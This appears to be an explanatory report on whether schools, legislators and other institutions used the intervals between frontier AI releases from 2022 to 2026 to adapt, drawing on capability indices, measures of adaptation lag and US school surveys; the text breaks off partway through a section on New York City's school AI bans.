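# Did society use the time that gradual AI releases gave it to adapt, 2022 to 2026?

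## What was the time between AI releases supposed to be used for?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing increasingly capable AI models in steps, partly so that society can adjust to each one. The term is used mainly by OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was most people's first experience of a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and generates new text. OpenAI and its main rivals, Anthropic and Google, have since released many frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given date.

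Instead of releasing AI in steps, a developer can work in private for years and then release one very powerful system, or keep the system to itself. OpenAI argues that gradual releases let the company see how people use and misuse a weaker model before it builds a stronger one, and give the public some warning of what is coming. Whether teachers, legislators and employers used that warning is a separate question from whether OpenAI was wise or sincere in offering it. To judge whether they used it, we need to know what they were supposed to do.

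A step can be a new model, as when GPT-4 followed GPT-3.5, or wider access to an existing model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, selected enterprise customers got it first, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. On 7 October, OpenAI announced a global rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT. The promise about society mostly concerns the steps from one model to the next, though a few weeks of restricted access can matter a good deal to those who get access early.

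### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI first explained what this time was for in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, in the essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (The company uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) OpenAI argued that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, learn firsthand what the systems are good and bad for, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. People could also work out together what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". The company preferred to release systems, watch what happened and make corrections rather than plan everything in advance, because most expert predictions about AI had turned out wrong.

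The same essay comes close to listing what needed to be done. OpenAI wanted independent audits of new systems before release, public standards for when a developer should stop a training run or withdraw a model, and some visibility for major governments into the largest training runs. It also wrote that the world's institutions would need more capability and experience before they could make complex decisions about AGI. People outside the company would have to do much of this work.

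OpenAI did not claim that gradual releases alone would give society enough time to adapt. It expected progress towards very powerful AI to be fast in the final stretch, even if it began slowly. It thought developers might have to slow down together at critical points, partly to let society catch up. It also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted.

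Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told TIME in May 2023 that "society is capable of adapting" and that people are savvier than many supposed experts think. He said OpenAI's role was to explain what it expected and put the technology where people could see it, while institutions and civil society decided what society wants. TIME's writer thought events had proved him right so far, citing serious discussions among lawmakers, new AI initiatives from the American and British governments, and a G7 plan to coordinate on guardrails. These are fair evidence that governments had noticed AI, but weak evidence of adaptation, since announcing an initiative takes little time.

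The next full account is OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025. It gives much less space to the promise of time for society to adapt, which is one of three purposes of iterative deployment, alongside learning about safety and misuse and putting the benefits into people's hands. The company added an explanation of why gradual release works. It had once pictured AGI as a sudden jump, which a developer could only practise for by treating current systems with far more caution than their apparent power called for. It now saw a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI considered the steady growth of AI's usefulness itself an advantage for safety, because the world meets slightly better capabilities each time. If a model's risks became unacceptable, however, it might restrict the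 model to trusted users or release only tools that the AI had developed.

On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) gave a more demanding version of the idea in *Our principles*. He wrote that society has to contend with each successive level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it, and that this "requires time". He described iterative deployment as part of a wider aim, which he called resilience, and gave two examples. Very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, so society needs countermeasures that work against any pathogen. Models are also getting better at hacking, so defenders need to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Altman said that this was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and that he expected periods in which the company would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going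 further. OpenAI had hesitated to release GPT-2, an early text generator, because of a worry that Altman now considers misplaced but credits with leading the company to iterative deployment.

In its first essay, in 2023, OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition gives society time. In its latest, in 2026, it wrote that society needs time to adjust, which a developer can believe while releasing models faster than anyone can adjust to them. OpenAI doesn't say in any of the three statements how much time would be enough, or how anyone could tell that society had finished adjusting to a given level. The word "level" is also vague. If every new leading model counts as one, adjusting to each is hopeless, as the dates below show. If levels are coarser, such as "can write a passable school essay" or "can find serious flaws in software", the task looks more reasonable.

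### Small steps, long intervals, and action

The promise combines three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

- Releases come in steps small enough to absorb.
- The intervals between releases are long enough to act in.
- Institutions do act in them.

This report is about what institutions did between releases, but the length of the intervals limits what anyone could fairly expect of them. It would be unfair to fault a parliament for not passing an AI law in seven weeks, but more reasonable after four years.

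Smaller releases do not by themselves give society more time to adapt. If capability rises by a fixed amount each year, a school that needs a year to rewrite its assessments faces the same amount of change whether a developer delivers it in two large releases or ten small ones. Smaller steps do let people see problems early, while a model is still too weak to cause the worst of them, but that only helps if somebody then acts on what they saw.

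### The releases, 2022 to 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale has no natural unit, but for reference, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in mid-2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

The table lists ChatGPT and selected models that led Epoch AI's index. Scores up to June 2026 come from one edition of the index, which has no score for the original ChatGPT; the most closely related model it includes is a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The GPT-6 Astra score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The November release dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The last column is calculated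 from the release dates.

| Model | Developer | Release | Index score | Weeks until a higher-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | November 2022 | none (GPT-3.5 Turbo: about 113) | – |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 126.5 | 6 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 9 |
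| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | about 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 166 (separate edition) | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November 2026 | joint top | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | joint top | – |

The joint top place is based on *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a late November post by the commentator thezvi, which reports that Epoch gave the two models equal scores. Small differences between the last few rows deserve little weight because Epoch revises its scores, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how it calculates them. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong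 (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, and the next-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports from Epoch's data that the lead changed 17 times from then until the summer of 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

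The time a model stays in the lead dropped sharply in early 2024 and has varied since, so it hasn't quite been the steady quickening that people often describe. The next three leaders each lasted five or six weeks. Leads then lengthened to between 12 and 15 weeks from June 2024 to March 2025, and in 2026 they have ranged from four to about 12 weeks. The rate of improvement, however, has stayed faster since early 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Progress on METR's separate measure, based on the length of task that a model can complete, also sped up in 2024.

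Some of the 17 changes of leader were too small or uncertain to count for much. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by 0.3 points, which is well within the margin of error, and schools didn't have to respond to it. Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro in one edition of Epoch's table and trails it in another. The index rose by 36 points from GPT-4 to Fable 5, so the average step was about two points. The largest came in September 2024, when o1-mini beat the previous best by more than six points. It was among the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By this measure, the claim that steps are small holds up fairly well.

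The claim about intervals does worse, and one reason is that no single company controls them. In Epoch's table of record-setters, nine of the 17 changes passed the lead from one developer to another. OpenAI could have spaced its own releases generously and the public would still have met new best models from Anthropic and Google. (The other eight were OpenAI overtaking itself, so it can't put the whole pace down to competition.)

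AI companies kept releasing models in quick succession in late 2026. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October. In November, according to TecAdmin, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, lists 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 in the year to that point. Many of these are cheaper or faster versions of existing models, so the total is a poor measure of how many new things society had to cope with.

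Comparing the index with the pace of an institution shows the difficulty more clearly. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are about 13 points apart, with wide error bars on both, and the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it moves about twice the gap between those two models in the two years an education ministry might take to write new guidance. The guidance may still be useful, depending on what it says. Advice on spotting one chatbot's typical errors goes out of date within months, but a decision to examine students in person holds however many models are released. The seven-week median therefore shows only that there was too little time to respond to each model separately, not that there was too little time to act.

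### Adaptation, preparedness and habituation

Adaptation here means changes in society that reduce the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of spread. For example, a town adapts to cars by building pavements and pedestrian crossings, so that fewer people get hit even though the cars are as fast and as numerous as before. The condition about spread matters because accidents would also fall, without any adaptation, if half the drivers sold their cars.

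Preparedness is the demonstrated ability to prevent, withstand or recover from a harm. For example, an office that emptied in three minutes at its last fire drill has shown some preparedness. Knowing that buildings can catch fire doesn't qualify, and neither does a written evacuation plan that nobody has tried.

Habituation is a weakening reaction to a repeated stimulus, whether or not the danger has changed. If a faulty alarm goes off in the same office every Tuesday, by the fifth week people stay at their desks. They may be right to do so while the alarms are false, but they'll also stay when there is a real fire.

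Fewer alarmed headlines and calmer poll answers could mean that people now handle AI better, or that they have stopped paying attention to it. Calm is evidence of adaptation only if someone has also measured AI's harms or tested whether people can deal with them.

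## How can the lag between a release and society's adjustment be measured?

To measure the lag, we need a start date, an end date and an agreed definition of when society has adjusted. Without that definition, a minister who set up an AI task force in early 2023 might say the country has adjusted, while a teacher who still can't tell whether a student wrote an essay might say it hasn't, and both could be right by their own standards.

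In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in material conditions, such as a new machine, and the changes in laws and customs that have to follow. Writers on AI have since tried to make the idea more precise.

### Holding the technology fixed

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. It divides the path from a model to its damage into five steps: someone develops a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has wider consequences. Developers act on the first two steps when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests or limit who can have it. People adapt by acting on the last three steps, by avoiding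 the harmful use, defending against it or remedying the damage.

Their example is spear phishing, the use of fraudulent messages tailored to a particular person. Suppose a criminal uses a general-purpose model to spear-phish the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state. To avoid this, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can make punishment likely enough to deter criminals. If the messages still arrive, the company can defend itself by training staff, using software that flags suspicious emails, and letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. If the criminal still gets in, one remedy is for the company to have planted false documents among the real ones. Another is for the government to make it less attractive for staff to work for the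 buyer, who often needs their unwritten know-how to make sense of the documents.

These adaptations work without making the AI weaker or rarer, so harm can rise while society adapts. In an invented example, criminals send 10,000 AI-written messages in one year and break in 100 times. Two years later, they send 100,000 with the same model and break in 500 times. Break-ins have risen fivefold, but the success rate per message has halved, so the defences have improved. Break-ins can also fall without better defences. If a developer closes the criminals' accounts, there may be fewer break-ins even though the targeted staff are no harder to fool. The success rate is also only a partial measure of adaptation, because successful avoidance would reduce the number of messages.

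Road deaths give one measure of how towns adapted to cars. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, notes that they began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, speed limits, awareness campaigns and changed attitudes to drink-driving all helped.

Bernardi and colleagues recommend that AI companies release their leading systems in stages, to give society more time to adapt. They treat staged release as a way to limit the systems' spread, not as a form of adaptation. To use the extra time, people have to identify and assess the risks, find and compare possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked. Understanding a danger isn't enough to get through these steps. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to introduce measures against smoking after its harms were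 widely understood.

### How long is the adaptation buffer?

Whether a lag is too long depends on the deadline. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, offers a deadline for AI misuse in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She describes the gap between the most advanced models and those available to everyone as an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and have a chance to prepare.

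The buffer runs out because once one developer has reached a given level of performance, others can match it for much less, even as the best models become more expensive to train. Bernardi and colleagues attribute this fall in cost to better training algorithms and hardware. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. Toner says it is often only a couple of years before something that required a world-class computing cluster can run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop.

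A rule about the most capable models continues to apply to a handful of companies, while a rule about any model that could help a novice attack a power grid applies to more people every year. Toner compares enforcing the second kind of rule to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land. She therefore thinks attempts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading can only buy time.

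The buffer can begin before anyone has built the dangerous model, as long as experts can clearly forecast it. Earlier forecasts or slower spread can therefore lengthen the buffer. In 2025, Toner thought it had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, but she didn't promise that it would be long enough. A new technique might suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking, and the operators of critical infrastructure might be very hard to change.

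We can learn little about misuse from a lag in months until we compare it with the buffer. A hospital that needs 18 months to secure its computers is in time if the buffer lasts two years but late if it lasts one. We can make this comparison in cybersecurity, where restricted releases in 2026 make the dates easier to establish.

The concept fits schools badly. Pupils got ChatGPT on the same day as their teachers, so schools had no warning before pupils could use it, unless we count earlier and weaker text generators. For a school, the useful measure is how long the harm continued.

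### What counts as a response

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the delay into parts. Embodied AI means robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world, and Liu is mainly concerned with their effect on workers, but the scheme is more widely useful:

- **Observational lag** is the time until the use of the technology, and its effects on particular tasks, become reliably visible.
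- **Institutional lag** is the time from a verified signal to a substantive response.
- **Distributive lag** is the time from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support for the people affected.

When robots start carrying goods in a warehouse while the staff go on picking and packing, official statistics record that the workers still have jobs, but generally not that some of their work has gone or that its pace has changed. Officials may therefore not notice the change for a long time. Liu suggests that a government could automatically review a case if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours in the affected tasks fell by more than 10%. These thresholds are illustrative and not based on data, but a trigger of this kind would provide a definite date from which to measure the institutional lag.

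Liu counts the lag as over only when there is a substantive response, meaning one that changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme of adjustment or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. The discussions among lawmakers and the G7 plan that TIME's writer counted in OpenAI's favour in May 2023 would therefore not have ended the lag. Counting the opening of a formal review seems generous, since a review can last for years without changing what anyone has to do.

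Liu also warns that a fast response can be misleading if coverage is poor. A regulator that responds within weeks to every robot it hears about still has a serious lag if employers report only a small share of their robots. The paper is useful here for its distinctions, but it doesn't measure any actual lags, and Liu concedes that direct data on the newer, general-purpose robots are thin.

### Four stages of response

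A simpler scale with four stages is enough for schools, parliaments and software companies. An institution reaches the *notice* stage when it acknowledges the change, the *rule* stage when it adopts a law or policy, the *practice* stage when people act differently, and the *effect* stage when harm is measurably lower.

The following invented school shows how much the choice of stage matters. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022.

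| Stage | What happens at the school | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The head teacher writes to parents about ChatGPT | End of January 2023 | 2 months |
| Rule | The governors adopt an AI policy | End of August 2023 | 9 months |
| Practice | Most teachers have pupils do their graded writing in class | End of December 2024 | 25 months |
| Effect | Pupils' unaided writing, which had got worse, recovers in a yearly test, with as many pupils using chatbots as before | End of May 2026 | 42 months |

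The school took anywhere from two months to three and a half years to respond, depending on which date is used. Newspapers and governments can easily establish the first two dates because letters and policies are dated. Finding the third requires asking or watching the teachers, and it depends on the choice of "most" as the threshold, since a threshold of a quarter of the teachers would give an earlier date. The last date is known only because this school happened to test unaided writing every year, starting before the trouble began, and a school without such a test could have reached the same point without knowing it.

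Liu's institutional lag usually ends at the rule stage, or slightly earlier if a formal review is enough, while adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense requires an effect. The stages can also happen out of order. A few teachers probably changed their assignments in the spring of 2023, well before the governors met, and another school might adopt the same policy without changing its practice.

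### How far AI moves during a 24-month law

A lag of two years means more if the technology changes quickly. One measure of that change is the time horizon reported by METR, a research nonprofit. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers time skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks, or estimate the time where they have no reliable measurement. They then have a model attempt the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, and the model may finish them much faster.

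If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days. A law that takes 24 months, or about 730 days, from first draft to entry into force gives these results:

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in task length over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | Full series since 2019 | about 13-fold |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | about 48-fold |
| Four months | Rounded figure in recent reports | 64-fold |
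| 89 days | Models since 2024 | about 300-fold |

The three doubling times in days come from METR's January update of the measure (METR, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the four-month figure. At the slowest rate, if a model could do one-hour tasks when officials began drafting the law, its successor can do 13-hour tasks when the law takes effect. With a doubling time of four months, the successor can do 64-hour tasks, which is more than a week and a half of full-time work.

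The wide spread in the last column is a reason for caution, because the doubling time is in an exponent and modest disagreements about it produce huge differences in the result. For a rough check, we can compare GPT-4, the leading model in August 2023, with GPT-5, which OpenAI released 24 months later. In METR's January figures, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, a 61-fold increase. On METR's previous set of tasks, they were 5.4 and 138 minutes, only about a 26-fold increase. METR also corrected a mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements, so both increases are approximate.

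These multiples exaggerate the difficulty for many laws. A ban on impersonating a candidate with a cloned voice, like a school's decision to examine in person, doesn't depend on how capable the models are. Laws run into trouble when their drafters specify a particular level of ability or assume that a person will always check the output. A system that could only draft an email in the first year may be sending thousands by itself in the third.

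A 13-fold increase in task length does not mean 13 times the harm, or even the usefulness. In a January note on the limitations of the measure, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. It put the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Institutions that deal with office software or physical tasks have had a different experience from those that deal with code.

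Even in software research, real work appears to be harder than the test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Yet *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks in METR's updated set that take a person about a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from this kind of company data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an institution may have more time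 to adapt than the table implies. AI still improved over this period, as the success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months.

The measure is also weakest for the newest models. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The best models had begun to solve some of the hardest tasks, so there were too few failures to show the limits of their ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, whose estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The January task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

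*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents a newer set of METR's measurements. Newsroom America reports that it includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. The models did worse on the judgement tasks, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that the models designed useful. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months from the update, which would mean roughly 100-fold growth over our 24 months. That rate is a reasonable estimate of progress on work with checkable answers, but a poor guide to how fast a law on, say, AI in social work goes out of date.

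### What remains hard to measure

Nobody can observe a world in which OpenAI kept its models private until 2026 and then released GPT-6 Astra to people who had never seen a chatbot. So if schools took three years to change their exams, we don't know whether gradual release saved them from something worse or only exposed them to three years of chatbot-written essays. Researchers can compare schools that changed early with schools that changed late, or run trials of a particular defence, as Bernardi and colleagues suggest. These methods can show whether a change reduces harm, but not whether the institution made the change because it had seen weaker models first.

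Harm is also difficult to trace to AI. Bernardi and colleagues consider AI's role in causing harm far more indirect and unpredictable than smoking's. A person who loses money to a fraudulent email rarely learns whether a model wrote it, so the police may have good figures for fraud but almost none for fraud committed with AI. Without figures for AI fraud, nobody can tell when the effect stage began.

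The start date is often just as uncertain. Starting with ChatGPT was reasonable for the invented school, but an employment ministry could start with that release, the first model that could do a substantial part of some job, or the first fall in hiring that economists could attribute to AI, and these may be years apart. Counting from the release makes the ministry look slow, while counting from the first clear sign of damage ignores any failure to look for it earlier. Liu's observational lag helps because it counts the time before the ministry noticed as a separate delay.

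Many responses also have no end date yet. An institution that hadn't reached the effect stage by the end of 2026 had a lag of at least 49 months, counting from ChatGPT's release. Averaging only the institutions that have finished leaves out the slowest ones and makes society look quicker than it is.

People who track these changes also fall behind. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained why the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, needed an update only nine months after its first edition. In that time, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. The three found effects on society harder to evaluate than test scores, partly because people need time to fit AI into their work.

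Most evidence for the practice stage comes from surveys, and their results depend on who is asked and what the question is. In the invented school, the head might say in 2024 that there is an AI policy, while half the teachers say they have never seen it and most pupils say nobody has mentioned it. A polling company that asked heads could report full coverage, and one that asked pupils could report almost none. The wording of questions about use matters as much, because "Have you ever tried a chatbot?" and "Do you use AI for work every week?" can produce very different figures in the same month. A rise from one survey to the next is good evidence of change only if the pollsters asked the same question of the same kind of people.

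## Did schools and universities adjust?

American schools have the longest record of AI use and of how schools responded, because RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, has surveyed their teachers, principals and district leaders since 2023. School districts, the local bodies that run public schools, usually make their own AI rules. By late 2026, most American teachers used AI and had attended at least one training session on it. But few had received written guidance on using it in their own work, and researchers had barely begun to test whether the training or guidance protected pupils' learning.

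### Use and response in American schools

A year after ChatGPT's release, American K–12 schools (kindergarten to grade 12) had made limited use of AI and done little to adjust to it. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) found that 18% of the 1,020 teachers surveyed in autumn 2023 used AI for teaching, and another 15% had tried it. *More Teachers Than Ever Before Are Trained on AI* (Banerji, 2025) reports that 23% of districts had trained teachers on AI. Only 5% of districts had an AI policy for students and another 31% were writing one, according to CSBA's *Teachers slow to embrace AI*, which draws on the same RAND survey.

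Teachers' use of AI then grew quickly. *Uneven Adoption of Artificial Intelligence Tools Among U.S. Teachers and Principals*, by Kaufman, Woo and colleagues, found that a quarter of English, maths and science teachers used AI for planning or teaching in spring 2024. That figure is probably too high, because it counted adaptive learning software and voice assistants such as Alexa as AI. A year later the share was 53%, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025).

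School AI policies spread at least as fast. Over the same year, the share of principals reporting one rose from 18% to 45% (the second figure is from eSchool News, 2026). The true increase may have been larger, because RAND's earlier question also counted looser "guidance". Schools did adjust, then, although they started from almost nothing.

Much less of this reached students. In 2025, 54% of students used AI for school, according to RAND's *Supporting Responsible AI Use in Schools*. But only 35% of district leaders said their schools trained students to use it, and more than 80% of students said their teachers hadn't explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork.

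Teachers' use may since have levelled off. Education Week's *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (2026) gives the results of the newspaper's own national surveys: 34% of teachers used AI tools in the classroom in 2023, 61% in 2025 and 62% in autumn 2026. But RAND found that the use of AI for teaching maths jumped from 45% to 74% between 2025 and 2026, so the plateau could owe something to the question or to a sample of only 590 teachers. Pupils' use kept rising. Among 12- to 18-year-olds, the share using AI for homework went from 40% in May 2025 to 49% a year later, according to EdexLive's *AI use among school students rises, but higher-income families are pulling ahead*. (RAND's 54% for 2025 evidently rests on a different question or age group, so it can't serve as the starting point here.)

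| Period | Use | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 18% of teachers | 23% of districts had trained teachers; 5% had an AI policy for students |
| Spring 2024 | 25% of English, maths and science teachers | 18% of principals reported a policy or guidance |
| Autumn 2024 | no comparable figure | 48% of districts had trained teachers |
| 2025 | 53% of English, maths and science teachers; 54% of students | 45% of principals reported a policy; 35% of district leaders reported training for students |
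| 2026 | 62% of teachers; 49% of teenagers, for homework | 64% of teachers had attended at least one training session |

The rows mix different surveys, so small differences between them mean little.

Districts trained teachers more slowly than they expected. In autumn 2023, according to Diliberti and colleagues, 60% of districts expected to have trained teachers by the following summer, but by autumn 2024, 48% had done so. What counted as training also varied, with some districts running full-day courses and others sending tips in emails and newsletters. RAND interviewed 14 district leaders about their programmes, and Banerji reports that all but one had made the training voluntary.

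In autumn 2025, half of teachers still reported no AI training at all, according to *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (Heubeck, 2026). About half of American school districts had provided training within two years of ChatGPT's release, but it took three years for training to reach half of teachers. Even a single session counted as training, and in the winter of 2025–26 only 9% of teachers said that theirs was ongoing.

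Schools with more money generally moved first. By autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, against 39% of high-poverty ones, according to *New RAND Research Reveals Growing AI Training Gap*, a summary of RAND's results by AI for Education, which sells such training. A similar gap has since opened in pupils' use of AI. In spring 2026, 57% of teenagers in families earning $150,000 or more used AI for homework, against 43% in families earning less than $50,000, according to RAND's *Higher-Income Parents More Likely to Use AI* (2026). A year earlier, both figures were about 39%.

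It isn't clear which group this hurts. The richer teenagers may be using AI as a patient tutor, or they may be letting it do more of their thinking. RAND leaves open whether the difference will widen or narrow existing gaps in achievement.

### Why principals and teachers give different answers

In February and March 2026, Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation asked 2,069 public-school teachers about guidance on ten tasks for which they might use AI, such as making worksheets or grading. Ash and Senseman, in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, report that 18% had received formal guidance, meaning something written or official. Another 48% had received only informal guidance, such as a conversation or a shared understanding among colleagues, and 34% had received none. This seems at first to conflict with the 45% of principals who had reported a policy a year earlier.

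Both answers can be true, because RAND asked principals whether their school or district had a policy on AI, whereas Gallup asked teachers what they had been told about their own work. Suppose a school forbids pupils to hand in essays written by a chatbot. Its principal can truthfully report a policy, even though teachers have no guidance on whether they may use AI to grade those essays. Policies aimed mainly at students seem to be the norm. *Study: The National AI Policy Landscape in K–12 Education* (Britten, 2026) examined the published policies of 122 districts and schools and found that 65% of the documents addressed mainly students. Only one organisation had a policy mainly for staff.

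RAND's data support this explanation. In 2025, 34% of the teachers RAND surveyed reported a policy on AI and academic integrity, a subject that does concern pupils. That is much closer to the principals' 45%.

The rest of the gap may come from policies that never reach the classroom, or from principals who count a conversation in a staff meeting as a policy. If informal guidance is included, 66% of the teachers Gallup surveyed had some guidance, which is more than the principals' figure. We can't tell how much each explanation contributes, because the two organisations surveyed different people a year apart. Principals can generally report whether a rule exists, but teachers are a better source on whether anyone follows it.

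When teachers do receive guidance, it often leaves the decision to them. According to Ash and Senseman, 58% of teachers had no guidance on using AI for grading and feedback, and most of those who did said it neither encouraged nor discouraged the practice.

Texas Public Radio's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026) describes an NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 teachers. Nearly eight in ten thought that schools should teach responsible use of AI, and a little more than half said that their students didn't use it in class at all. This lack of classroom use could be neglect or a sensible adjustment, since teachers can adapt to AI without using it in class, for example by having pupils write by hand under supervision. Few of these surveys cover such changes, so they probably miss some of the most important adaptation.

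### What the written policies require

Britten sorted the 122 policies into five levels, from active encouragement to prohibition:

| Level | What the policy does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promotes AI and gives open access | 3.3% |
| 2 | Sets out approved uses in a formal framework | 27.9% |
| 3 | Permits AI when the teacher authorises it | 44.3% |
| 4 | Restricts it tightly, with emphasis on penalties | 17.2% |
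| 5 | Prohibits it | 7.4% |

The most common policy, at level 3, leaves the decision to individual teachers, so the district itself decides little. A pupil may then face one rule in history and the opposite rule in biology.

Britten writes in one place that "nearly 30%" of the districts and schools restrict or prohibit AI, and elsewhere in the same article that nearly 25% do. The second figure is right, because the table lists 30 of 122 organisations, or 24.6%. Levels 3 and 4 also overlap, because some level 4 policies allow AI with a teacher's permission, which is the defining feature of level 3.

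These shares are not national estimates, and Britten doesn't claim they are. The sample mixes whole districts with single schools and relies on published documents. A district with nothing in writing would be hard to include, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many districts have no policy. *Students Are Experiencing AI in Very Different Ways. Is That a Problem?* (Vilcarino, 2026) gives a bleaker figure from a national survey in autumn 2025, in which 73% of educators said their district had no districtwide AI initiative.

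At least 37 states have official AI guidance for schools, according to The Korea Times' *AI banned for elementary, middle school students in NYC* (2026). Although 63% of Britten's districts and schools are in states with such guidance, only 15.6% cite it in their own policies. Some of the guidance may not help much with cheating, the problem that first alarmed schools. According to Chalkbeat's *What to know about NYC's student AI ban*, reporters who reviewed the state documents found that few included concrete strategies to prevent or detect it.

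### New York City's two bans

New York City's school system, the largest in the United States, has restricted AI twice. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the city put it on a list of restricted websites, alongside Netflix and YouTube, though schools could ask for access. Los Angeles and other large districts also blocked ChatGPT, Education Week (2023) reported.

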